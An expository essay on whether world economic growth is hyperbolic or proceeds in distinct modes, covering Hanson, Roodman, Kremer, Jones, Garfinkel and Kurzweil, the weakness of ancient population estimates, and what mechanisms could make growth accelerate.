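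Hanson therefore prefers a version with three modes and an adjustable transition between them. If x is the output of an old mode and y that of a new one, the combined output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is ordinary addition. A large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and a value close to zero makes the change very gradual. The fit has an average error of 1.7%.

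| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part | Transition from the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | sharp (a = 2.4) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | very gradual (a = 0.094) |

Hanson attributes the difference between the transitions to competition. Farmers and hunters needed the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other, as better farming freed workers for factories.

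Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hanson also counts an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. If the next jump in growth rate resembles one of the three between these modes, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-exponential version gives a range from less than three weeks to four years.

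The timing is less certain. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as earlier modes did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson concludes that a transition is likely within a century if faster modes are possible. The forecasts of both speed and date depend on very little data, namely two economic transitions and a biological precedent that Hanson admits isn't directly comparable.

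Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. This is impressive, although Hanson chose the number of terms after seeing the twentieth-century data. The preferred three-mode version predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, so Hanson trusts the model's growth rates more than its transition dates.

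The two pictures are more alike in the long run than they seem, because a series of ever-faster modes would also end in a singularity, as Roodman points out. Suppose that every mode lasts for ten doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before. A mode that doubles output every two weeks then lasts 20 weeks, the next lasts less than a day, and all later ones together take only minutes, so the infinite series ends after about 141 days. Growth across the modes is hyperbolic, even though it is exponential within each one. Hanson thinks an infinite series is unreasonable and expects physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of another transition.

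A hyperbola and a sequence of growth modes give very different predictions for the near future. A long period of steady growth is evidence against a hyperbola, but it is normal in a sequence of modes until the next transition begins. Hanson's idea is therefore easier to reconcile with modern history, but also harder to refute, because a missing transition can always be explained as late.

### The test of steady modern growth

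Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a pace Roodman calls remarkably steady. For much of that time, the country has been near the economic frontier, where growth has to come from new methods because there is nobody to copy. Growth at the frontier did not speed up as world output rose about a hundredfold, although one would expect it to if a larger world economy meant faster innovation.

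Roodman's model also does badly when he applies it to income per person. The sudden rise in income after centuries of near-stagnation pushes the world estimate of B up to 1.7. With a B that large, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

World output accelerated for longer than frontier income, partly because poorer countries were catching up. The table compares actual growth in Roodman's output figures with the rate given by the fitted equation. That rate leaves out shocks and is calculated from the size of the world economy in the middle of each period.

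| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2010 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.8% |

For a century and a half, output grew faster than the fitted equation predicts. Like population growth, output growth peaked in the 1960s. It reached about 5% a year and then fell while the equation's rate kept rising, so the two rates happen to agree for 1970–1990. The fit looks good over the whole period partly because the early boom offsets the later shortfall.

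Hanson's models also overestimate growth, though by less. A doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, but output took 19 years to double after 2000. The preferred version is further off, because its industrial mode grows by about 11% a year and is supposed to make up half of the mixture by 2020, which implies overall growth of 5% to 6% a year at that date.

Roodman allows that the slowdown may be a pause of a century or so, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. In a hyperbolic model, though, the amount of growth matters more than the number of years, so the slowdown is a larger exception than sixty years out of twelve thousand would suggest. World output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, and more than three of those doublings, about a fifth of the total, came after 1960. According to the fitted equation, the growth rate should have tripled over those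 doublings, but it fell by more than a quarter.

The slowdown also greatly changes the projected date of the singularity. The equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate, so it starts from about 7% a year in 2019. Without further shocks, that leads to a singularity in the mid-2040s. Starting from the actual rate of 3.6% and keeping B at 0.55 delays it to about 2071. Starting from 2%, a typical rate for rich countries, delays it to about 2110.

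Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's who has made similar adjustments, thinks the original dates are too early and gives more weight to the later ones. He also doubts that the model can predict when growth will speed up. He thinks past acceleration depended on extra output supporting more people, and that this link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Advanced AI might restore the link in another form, but a curve fitted to the past can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive. Davidson considers the model useful mainly as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically again.

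## How reliable are the historical figures behind these curves?

Any curve fitted to thousands of years of population or output relies mostly on figures for times when nobody was counting. Most countries held their first modern census in the nineteenth century or later. Guinnane (2023) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that many of the figures economists use for earlier dates are little more than guesses.

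### Where the population figures come from

Researchers can in principle estimate ancient populations from genes or archaeological remains, but Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, judged neither method good enough yet for world totals over many millennia. Most published estimates are educated guesses, and the most influential come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The *Atlas* gives country figures as far back as 400 BC, about which McEvedy and Jones wrote, "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For the time before 10,000 BC, Newberry notes, they reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorillas.

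Guinnane's 2021 working paper reconstructs how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population figures. Sometimes they worked backwards from the first census, and sometimes they gave a country the growth rate of another that seemed similar. Their figure for Afghanistan, for example, is exactly half of Iran's at every date before 1900. In their estimates, the population of 35% of countries doubles between AD 1 and 1000. The earliest evidence they cite for Burma is a count of houses in 1783, but their estimates start more than two thousand years earlier.

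Such methods can miss large changes in growth, as they did for England. The historians Wrigley and Schofield reconstructed England's population from records of births and deaths, and found that it grew by 0.5% a year from 1600 to 1650 and then declined slightly over the next fifty years. The *Atlas* shows an increase of 750,000 in each half-century.

McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, which makes their figures a poor independent measure of economic growth. They also defended a low world population total for AD 1 by arguing that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed on. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) points out that using such figures as evidence that population grew along a smooth exponential would be circular. The figures are not good evidence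 against hyperbolic growth either, since an assumption of steady growth would tend to hide it.

Better evidence often doesn't exist. Book and Sword reports that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

### How one guess passes from dataset to dataset

The standard sources agree closely, mainly because they copy one another. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) is the best-known economic study to argue that population growth has been proportional to population. It took most of its figures from McEvedy and Jones, and those for dates before 10,000 BC from a 1960 magazine article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who later conceded that his treatment had not been very professional. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) then used Kremer's figures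 in another growth model.

Angus Maddison's estimates, which Nielsen used and Roodman's series builds on, draw on much the same sources. According to Guinnane, Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, and changed only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Our World in Data uses growth rates from the Maddison database for the part of its long-run GDP series before 1820.

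HYDE, a database that climate researchers use to reconstruct past land use, takes its figures for the years before 1950 largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, so it is not really a separate source (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*). Newberry considers it essentially identical to the *Atlas* for most of history, but still rates HYDE the best available.

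HYDE includes error ranges, which its compilers based partly on their own judgement. Newberry gives these as ±10% for 1800, ±25% for 1700, ±50% for 850 and ±75% for AD 1. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues estimate that 4.4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million.

### Output before 1800 is mostly population

Economists know even less about ancient incomes. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, calculated them from Kremer's population figures. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher, with each extra percentage point of growth corresponding to about $1,165 more income, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that this relationship also held in earlier times and used it to estimate income from each period's population growth. The other method, which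 Maddison preferred, is to assume a constant income near subsistence before 1500.

When De Long reprinted his estimates in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he acknowledged how he had filled the gaps. "Lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air", he wrote, by inferring from very slow population growth that people lived close to subsistence. He could check the general level of income against skeletons, which show that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today. That difference suggests severe poverty. But skeletons can't show whether income rose by a tenth or a third between two particular centuries, and a fitted curve depends on that kind of detail.

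In the version of De Long's series that most later writers use, world output grew about 470-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800. Population grew 225-fold and income per person only 2.1-fold, and De Long had calculated the income figures from population growth. A hyperbolic curve in ancient output therefore does not independently confirm one in ancient population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found in this series that growth rates rise with the size of the economy, but without examining the estimates in depth.

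De Long's preferred version also multiplies the growth in income since 1800 by nearly four, to allow for the value of goods that didn't exist before. He calls the factor somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment raises average output growth between 1800 and 1990 from 2.0% to 2.7% a year, which makes the modern acceleration look sharper.

### How much one wrong figure matters

In Kremer's table, world population is 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Suppose the first and last figures are right and the AD 1 figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

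| Population in AD 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Annual growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With Kremer's figure of 170 million, growth speeds up by about 60% after AD 1. With the lower figure it speeds up by a factor of 2.6, and with the higher one it slows down. With 231 million, 36% above Kremer's figure, the population grows exponentially at a constant rate throughout. Applying HYDE's 75% margin to Kremer's figure gives a range of about 43 to 298 million, which covers all these cases. McEvedy and Jones had also used the shape of the curve to defend the *Atlas* figure for AD 1.

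These errors barely change Roodman's explosion date, but they matter a great deal for the claim that a single accelerating process has continued for twelve thousand years.

### Garfinkel's review

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tests the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which it defines as the view that, from at least the start of farming until the twentieth century, the economic growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. The rival view is that growth rates rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, in a separate transition rather than as the continuation of an older trend.

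The comparison has to rely on data from before the transition. Both views predict that growth was faster in 1900 than in 1000, and Garfinkel points out that a population with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards would also give a scale effect B above zero in a regression. He fitted the growth equation to population figures from 10,000 BC onwards, adding later dates one by one. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval was about −0.2 to 0.5.

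When he gave more weight to longer intervals, B did come out above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of a single interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without it the result disappeared. This is unsurprising given the raw figures in Kremer's table, where population grows by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC and more slowly than that in every later interval until AD 1000, even though there are five times as many people by then as in 1000 BC.

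Garfinkel gives little weight to these regressions because he distrusts the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Garfinkel also looked at newer evidence from radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists count the dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period in a region, correct for the greater loss of older material, and treat the result as a rough measure of population. Most of the published graphs show a large, sudden rise, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. In many, the population then stays flat or declines. This pattern looks more like a jump than a steady acceleration, although Garfinkel based this on the published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. An earlier draft also used genetic data, but these measure "effective"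 population, which can fall while the total rises, for example when one group wipes out another.

Garfinkel concludes that there is almost no evidence that the modern rise in growth continued an old hyperbolic trend, and that a one-off transition fits at least as well. He says there is significant ignorance about premodern growth overall.

### The replies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data, and said the factor-of-1.5 error in AD 1 was enough to undermine the comparison. But he denied that the criticism favours a one-off transition. He argued that discarding bad data removes one piece of support for continuous acceleration and otherwise returns us to our prior beliefs. He thought these favour a process that accelerates continuously but irregularly, because it needs fewer adjustable parameters than a series of separate exponentials. He also said the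 idea that farming and industry were sudden breaks comes from the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere.

Christiano also argued that growth can't have continued at the pace of AD 1 to 1700 since 10,000 BC, because on Kremer's figures only about 92,000 people would have been alive at that earlier date. This is a good argument, but it too depends on the figure for AD 1. If 255 million people were alive then, the implied starting population is 1.5 million, which is low but hard to exclude. Moving the end date from 1500 to 1700 also adds two centuries that may already belong to the modern transition. Garfinkel notes that maize and potatoes from the Americas helped feed a population surge in the Old World during that time.

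Garfinkel bases his prior largely on the views of economic historians, most of whom he believes see the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth works. He finds it telling that the revolution began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. Christiano treats such regional differences as noise around a long trend, in which a delay of a few centuries is unremarkable. Better population figures alone would not settle this disagreement, which is about how much weight to give historical detail relative to a simple model.

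Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about the radiocarbon series. Christiano doubted that it can track population when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. He also noted that a random, continuously accelerating process often produces curves that look like two separate exponentials. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the series is useless for this purpose. He expected a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz to supersede his own, and Lintz's master's thesis reached a similar result. It found a few jumps, long stagnation and no clear link between population and growth until the last few hundred years. In China, population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. Lintz prefers radiocarbon data to Kremer's guesses but has said that much of the work was rushed, so the thesis supports Garfinkel but doesn't settle the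 disagreement.

Roodman mainly objected to the choice of hypothesis. A growth rate "in proportion to" the size of the economy means B = 1, but a smaller positive B, such as his own estimate of 0.55, also leads to a singularity. He argued that rejecting B = 1 shows only that Kremer's version was wrong. He also criticised the lack of an explicit model of the errors. Garfinkel agreed that whether B > 0 is the more important question and that his own document had switched between the two hypotheses.

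Garfinkel's interval for the years up to 1700 excludes B = 1, but it includes zero and reaches almost to Roodman's estimate. The premodern figures are therefore compatible with plain exponential growth and very nearly with Roodman's hyperbola, even before allowing for errors in the figures. Roodman's margin for B is much narrower because he treats the estimates as data and includes the last three centuries.

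Holden Karnofsky had cited Roodman's projection in arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he writes that if the old data turned out not to fit, Roodman's extrapolation would need replacing, probably with something like Hanson's growth modes, which also allow for explosive growth this century. He admits that there is no strong reason to expect such modes to follow a regular pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker. That seems right, and much of the case would then depend on theories of why growth should accelerate at all, rather than on the curve.

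## What could make growth speed itself up?

The most developed theory of accelerating growth starts from a difference between ideas and other goods. Only one farmer at a time can use a particular ox, but any number can use the idea of ploughing at once. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write the program only once.

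If ideas come from people, nonrivalry creates a feedback loop. A larger population makes more discoveries, each discovery can raise everyone's productivity, and a more productive economy can feed a larger population, which makes discoveries even faster. Von Foerster and his co-authors had a looser version of this loop in mind in 1960 when they wrote about communication and coalitions, but they assumed the hyperbolic equation, which Kremer later derived from assumptions about farming, births and invention.

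### From ideas to a hyperbola

Kremer begins with production. On a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A·p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Income per person, A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as the population grows.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple model this happens at once, so income always equals ȳ and population is

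p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Here 1 − α is land's share of output, and Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of it. With that value, doubling A supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

The last assumption is about invention. Each person has the same chance of discovering something, however many other people there are, and a discovery improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g is the inventiveness of an average person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

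growth rate of p = g·p/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B = 1.

The singularity requires both halves of the loop. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the Malthusian half would produce only exponential population growth. If instead population grew at a constant rate regardless of technology, the growth rate of technology would rise exponentially, and technology would follow a double exponential, which has no singularity.

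The assumption about invention does most of the work, and it is also the easiest to doubt. Why should a discovery bring the same percentage improvement at every stage? Following an earlier paper by Jones, Kremer also considers a more general version, in which technology grows at the rate g·p·A^(−β). The exponent β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. With β = 0 we are back in the simple model, and with β = 1 each discovery adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Substituting for A gives

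B = 1 − β × (land's share)

If land's share is one third, setting β = 1 lowers B to two thirds, which postpones the singularity. At β = 3, B is zero and population growth is only exponential. Land matters less in an economy that can also build up capital. If its share is one tenth, B is still 0.7 when β = 3.

### Does population growth follow population?

Kremer tested the theory on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. In a simple regression, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

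Roodman quotes an estimate of B = 1.22, which comes from a more flexible regression on data to 1960. At that value, the growth rate rises about 2.3-fold when population doubles. But it is one of four estimates, which range from 0.91 to 1.43 depending on the end date and how much weight long periods get. Kremer advises treating them with skepticism. Explaining a value above 1 would also require an extra assumption, such as that each person is more inventive in a larger population, perhaps because cities bring people together.

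Much of the evidence consists of guesses about ancient populations, but Kremer reasonably defends the oldest ones. A Stone Age estimate may be wrong by a large factor, but population growth must still have been tiny. On these figures, it was below 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC and averaged 0.037% a year over the next ten thousand years. No plausible error would remove this fifty-fold difference. However, a single jump in the growth rate when farming began would also produce it, so it is weak evidence that the growth rate is proportional to population.

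The regressions also can't reliably distinguish one accelerating curve from another. When Kremer used the calendar year in place of population, it explained almost nothing. But for some values of its constant, an exponential function of the year could entirely displace population as an explanatory variable. A growth rate that rises exponentially with time produces a double exponential, so the data are compatible with a curve that has no singularity. Kremer prefers population on the theoretical ground that few economic variables grew exponentially over this period, but that doesn't settle the shape of the curve.

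### Five regions that lost contact

A better test of the link between people and ideas would compare populations that had no contact with one another. Neighbouring countries copy each other's technology, and Kremer points out that Belgium is rich without having invented most of the technology it uses. The end of the last Ice Age created isolated populations around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby.

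If all five regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia's hunter-gatherers came next. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

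The table gives Kremer's figures for land and population. The last column shows the simple model's densities for 1500, after Kremer chose its one free constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
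| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to size, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. Including Flinders Island would make it 1 in 120.

The test is weaker than those odds suggest. The odds are calculated as if every order were equally likely, but a large landmass also has more species to domesticate and more kinds of terrain, and either could speed up progress even if population had no effect. Kremer already knew the order when he built the model, and he ranked the technologies by judgement. Population density doesn't clearly separate Australia from Tasmania unless one allows for Australia's deserts. The two islands are mainly evidence that very small groups lose skills, which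 may have little bearing on how invention speeds up among millions.

The model also gets the quantities wrong. Its estimate of population density in the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. Matching the Old World requires population to affect growth more than six times as strongly as it does in the regressions. Kremer suggests several reasons for the discrepancies, including differences in land quality, too low an estimate for 10,000 BC and limited contact across the Sahara. But the calibration that matches the Old World also implies that it was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, when actual growth was about 0.25%, and that the singularity would occur in about 1573.

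Even so, the comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve fitted to world population. It is evidence against the idea that technology advances at the same pace however many people there are, but it can't show that the effect of population is strong enough, or of the right form, to produce hyperbolic growth.

### The same loop without a singularity

In 1988, five years before Kremer, the demographer Ronald Lee combined Malthus with population-driven invention. In Lee's model, as Roodman describes it, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, and the solutions are double exponentials. Doubling the population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, rather than doubling it as in the simple hyperbolic model.

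Lee's explanation is slightly different. He followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt better techniques. Kremer objects that incomes and innovation rose together over most of history, even though higher incomes should have eased that pressure. This disagreement about causes doesn't explain why the singularity disappears, because either explanation could go with either equation. We can't infer from either one whether doubling the population should double the growth rate or only raise it by a fixed amount.

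Jones reaches steady growth by a different route. His semi-endogenous model keeps the idea that people produce technology, but population grows at a constant rate n for reasons outside the model, and β is above zero. Progress keeps getting harder while the number of researchers keeps rising. Technology can grow steadily only if these two effects cancel, which happens when

growth rate of technology = n/β

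(This doesn't account for researchers who duplicate each other's work.) With n = 1% and β = 3, technology improves by a third of a percent a year. A larger population still raises the level of technology, but technology improves faster only if the population grows faster.

What happens to technology therefore depends on the answers to two separate questions, how population behaves and whether progress gets harder.

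| Population | Progress stays equally easy (β = 0) | Progress gets harder (β above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows technology, as in Malthus | Singularity | Singularity if β × land's share is below 1 |
| Grows at a constant rate | Double exponential | Exponential |
| Stays constant | Exponential | Slower and slower, without a ceiling |
| Shrinks at a constant rate | Levels off | Levels off |

The last row matters because, as Jones notes, birth rates in rich countries as a group are already too low to keep population constant. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year, β is 3, and the number of researchers starts to fall by 0.5% a year. By his formula, technology would level off at about 1.9 times its present state.

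Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in American income per person since 1950. He attributes the rest to more schooling, more people in work, better use of talent and a rising share of people doing research. None of these other sources can rise forever. Years of schooling, for example, are limited by the length of a life. In his account, American growth was steady because temporary gains happened to add up that way, and it could eventually fall to about 0.3% a year.

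Roodman finds steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. In a standard growth model where output feeds back into every input, including technology and population, constant growth almost never occurs. Economists get it by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Population is the most natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. The temporary gains that Jones lists can explain part of that steady income growth, although it takes some luck for them to offset the slowdown in population growth so closely.

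### Are ideas getting harder to find?

To estimate β, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares productivity growth with the number of people working to produce it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper finds the same pattern in crops, medicine and individual firms.

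Jones converts these results into values of β. The value for Moore's law is only 0.2, because the 18-fold increase in effort was small compared with the improvement in chips over the period. It is 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Kremer's estimate for modern growth was only 0.6, but he used population growth as the measure of effort, and the number of researchers has grown much faster. In the OECD countries, it rose by 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003.

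*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) complicates the interpretation. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't account for declined.

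Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may have begun to patent smaller ones. But if Fort and colleagues are right, something other than research has been slowing firms down. In that case, the true β is below 3, because that estimate attributes the slowdown to research. A lower β would make acceleration more likely, provided that whatever is slowing firms down doesn't continue.

Growth can still accelerate as new ideas get harder to find, because a growing economy can also devote more to research. Roodman examines this in a model where output is invested in technology, capital, population and education, and only natural resources are fixed, with a share of one tenth. Growth in this model still tends to explode as long as one exponent, 1 − β, is above −9. When he recalculates the American figures of Bloom and colleagues to fit his model, he gets about −3, well above that threshold.

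Whether growth accelerates depends on how much of the economy is fixed. As in Kremer's model, β multiplied by the fixed share must be below 1. An exponent of −3 means β = 4, so growth accelerates with a fixed share of one tenth but not with a share of one quarter or more. A share of a quarter or a third isn't extreme for a farming economy, where land is the main constraint.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes extra output produces extra people. If population no longer responds to output, labour becomes another input that the loop can't increase. With Roodman's other illustrative values unchanged, the fixed share rises to four tenths and the largest β that still allows an explosion drops from 10 to about 2.5, which is below his own estimate of 4. On these numbers, growth can keep accelerating as ideas get harder to find, but only while rising output keeps increasing the population.

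### How the loop broke

In most of the world, rising prosperity stopped speeding up population growth in the twentieth century. Roodman notes that the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The fall in birth rates that accompanies economic development is part of the demographic transition.

Kremer extended the simple model so that population takes time to respond to income, and its growth rate rises with income only up to a point and then falls. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up and income barely rises. But progress accelerates as population grows, and eventually technology improves faster than population can grow. Income then passes the level at which population growth is fastest, and further gains in income slow population growth. This slowdown ends the acceleration well before any singularity, without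 famine or overcrowding.

Oded Galor explains more specifically why richer parents have fewer children. According to Roodman's summary, better technology raises the demand for skilled workers, so parents have fewer children and invest more in educating each one. In Galor's Unified Growth Theory, this accounts for both the take-off of incomes and the later fall in births. Kremer lists other explanations that may also apply, such as that higher wages mean parents give up more income when they spend time on children, especially as women's wages catch up with men's.

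In a popular version of this history, the economy was heading for a singularity until about 1960. More food had always meant more people and therefore more inventors. Once extra wealth stopped leading to extra people, it no longer produced more inventors, and the economy settled into ordinary growth.

Falling birth rates weakened the feedback loop between population and technology, but they don't fully explain why growth hasn't kept accelerating. Population growth slowed, yet the population still rose from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion today. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to the number of people, as in Kremer's simple model, technology should now be improving about 2.7 times as fast as it did then. Kremer notes that in the version with β = 0, technology keeps accelerating after the demographic transition because the population is still rising. Income per person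 in the leading economies has shown no comparable acceleration.

The demographic transition explains why world population stopped growing hyperbolically, but explaining why technology didn't keep accelerating requires a second cause, such as progress becoming harder. Dating this change in population growth to 1960 also fits the world as a whole better than the countries at the technological frontier. American population growth had begun to slow in the nineteenth century, so the link between income and family size was weakening there long before growth slowed worldwide.

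### What a mechanism adds to a curve

Roodman argues that his projection of world output is less naive than pure curve-fitting because the equation is a special case of standard growth models. This connection is real, and it answers the objection that a hyperbola is an arbitrary shape. But the forecast itself is still largely curve-fitting, because the date of 2047 comes from fitting one equation to total output. Roodman did not measure how births respond to income or how discoveries respond to research and use those results to build the forecast.

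The advantage of a mechanism is that researchers can test its parts without waiting for the curve to fail. They can use birth records to check whether richer families have more children, and data on research to check whether a discovery takes more researchers than it used to. A forecaster who relied on the Malthusian loop would have had a warning in the falling birth rates of the 1970s and 1980s, even while the population total still seemed to support the doomsday curve.

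A mechanism for acceleration also implies when the acceleration should end. In Kremer's model, it should end when population stops rising with income, or when progress becomes hard enough to outweigh the growing number of inventors. Kremer published in 1993, 25 years after population growth had peaked, so he did not predict the change. But his conditions can be checked today, whereas the 1960 equation gives no condition under which it stops applying.

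A forecaster can know the mechanism behind accelerating growth well and still be unable to tell when growth will take off, or whether it will. Roodman simulated his model twice from a primitive economy. When capital, technology and education started at 0.03117 of the initial population level, the economy stagnated for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800. When they started at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, it never escaped from poverty.

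On the evidence so far, the old acceleration could resume if birth rates went back to rising with income, which hardly anyone expects, or if wealth could add to the number of researchers in some other way. Jones sees room for this in the short run, since fewer than 10 million of the world's people work in research and many talented people in China, India and elsewhere have never had the chance to do so. That supply of new researchers would run out too. For acceleration to last, something would have to replace people in the feedback loop, and the main candidate is automated research.

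## Have technologies improved at an accelerating rate?

Population and output measure technology only indirectly. A more direct method is to record how much better or cheaper a single technology, such as the computer, gets each year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses such records to support the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the rate of technological progress grows exponentially because each advance provides better tools for making the next. This feedback doesn't require a growing population, so falling birth rates would not stop it.

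### Two meanings of "accelerating"

The claim that progress speeds up exponentially has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a technology's absolute gains grow exponentially while its percentage growth rate stays constant. For example, a technology that doubles in power every ten years gains twice as much in each decade as in the one before. In the strong sense, the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the technology follows a double exponential.

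Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, uses both senses of acceleration. He defines exponential growth as multiplication by a constant factor and writes that technological change is exponential, then adds that the data show "double" exponential growth. His best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This requires only the weak sense, since ordinary exponential growth with a ten-year doubling time gives about 15,000 years. In a 2006 talk, Kurzweil first said that information technologies double their power every year, and then that the growth is really double exponential (Kurzweil, 2006).

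The essay also contains a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Together these give dW/dt = c1·c2·W, which is plain exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the amount spent on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

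dW/dt = c2·N·V, with N = c3·e^(c4·t)

The growth rate of knowledge is now c1·c2·N, so it rises exponentially along with spending. The feedback between computers and knowledge produces the first exponential, and the assumption that spending grows exponentially adds the second. If spending levelled off, knowledge in the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

The essay's printed solution is wrong because it simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises linearly, instead of a double exponential. Kurzweil derived the double exponential correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the appendix, he also considers equations whose solutions become infinite in a finite time. He rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world and thinks the data match a double exponential.

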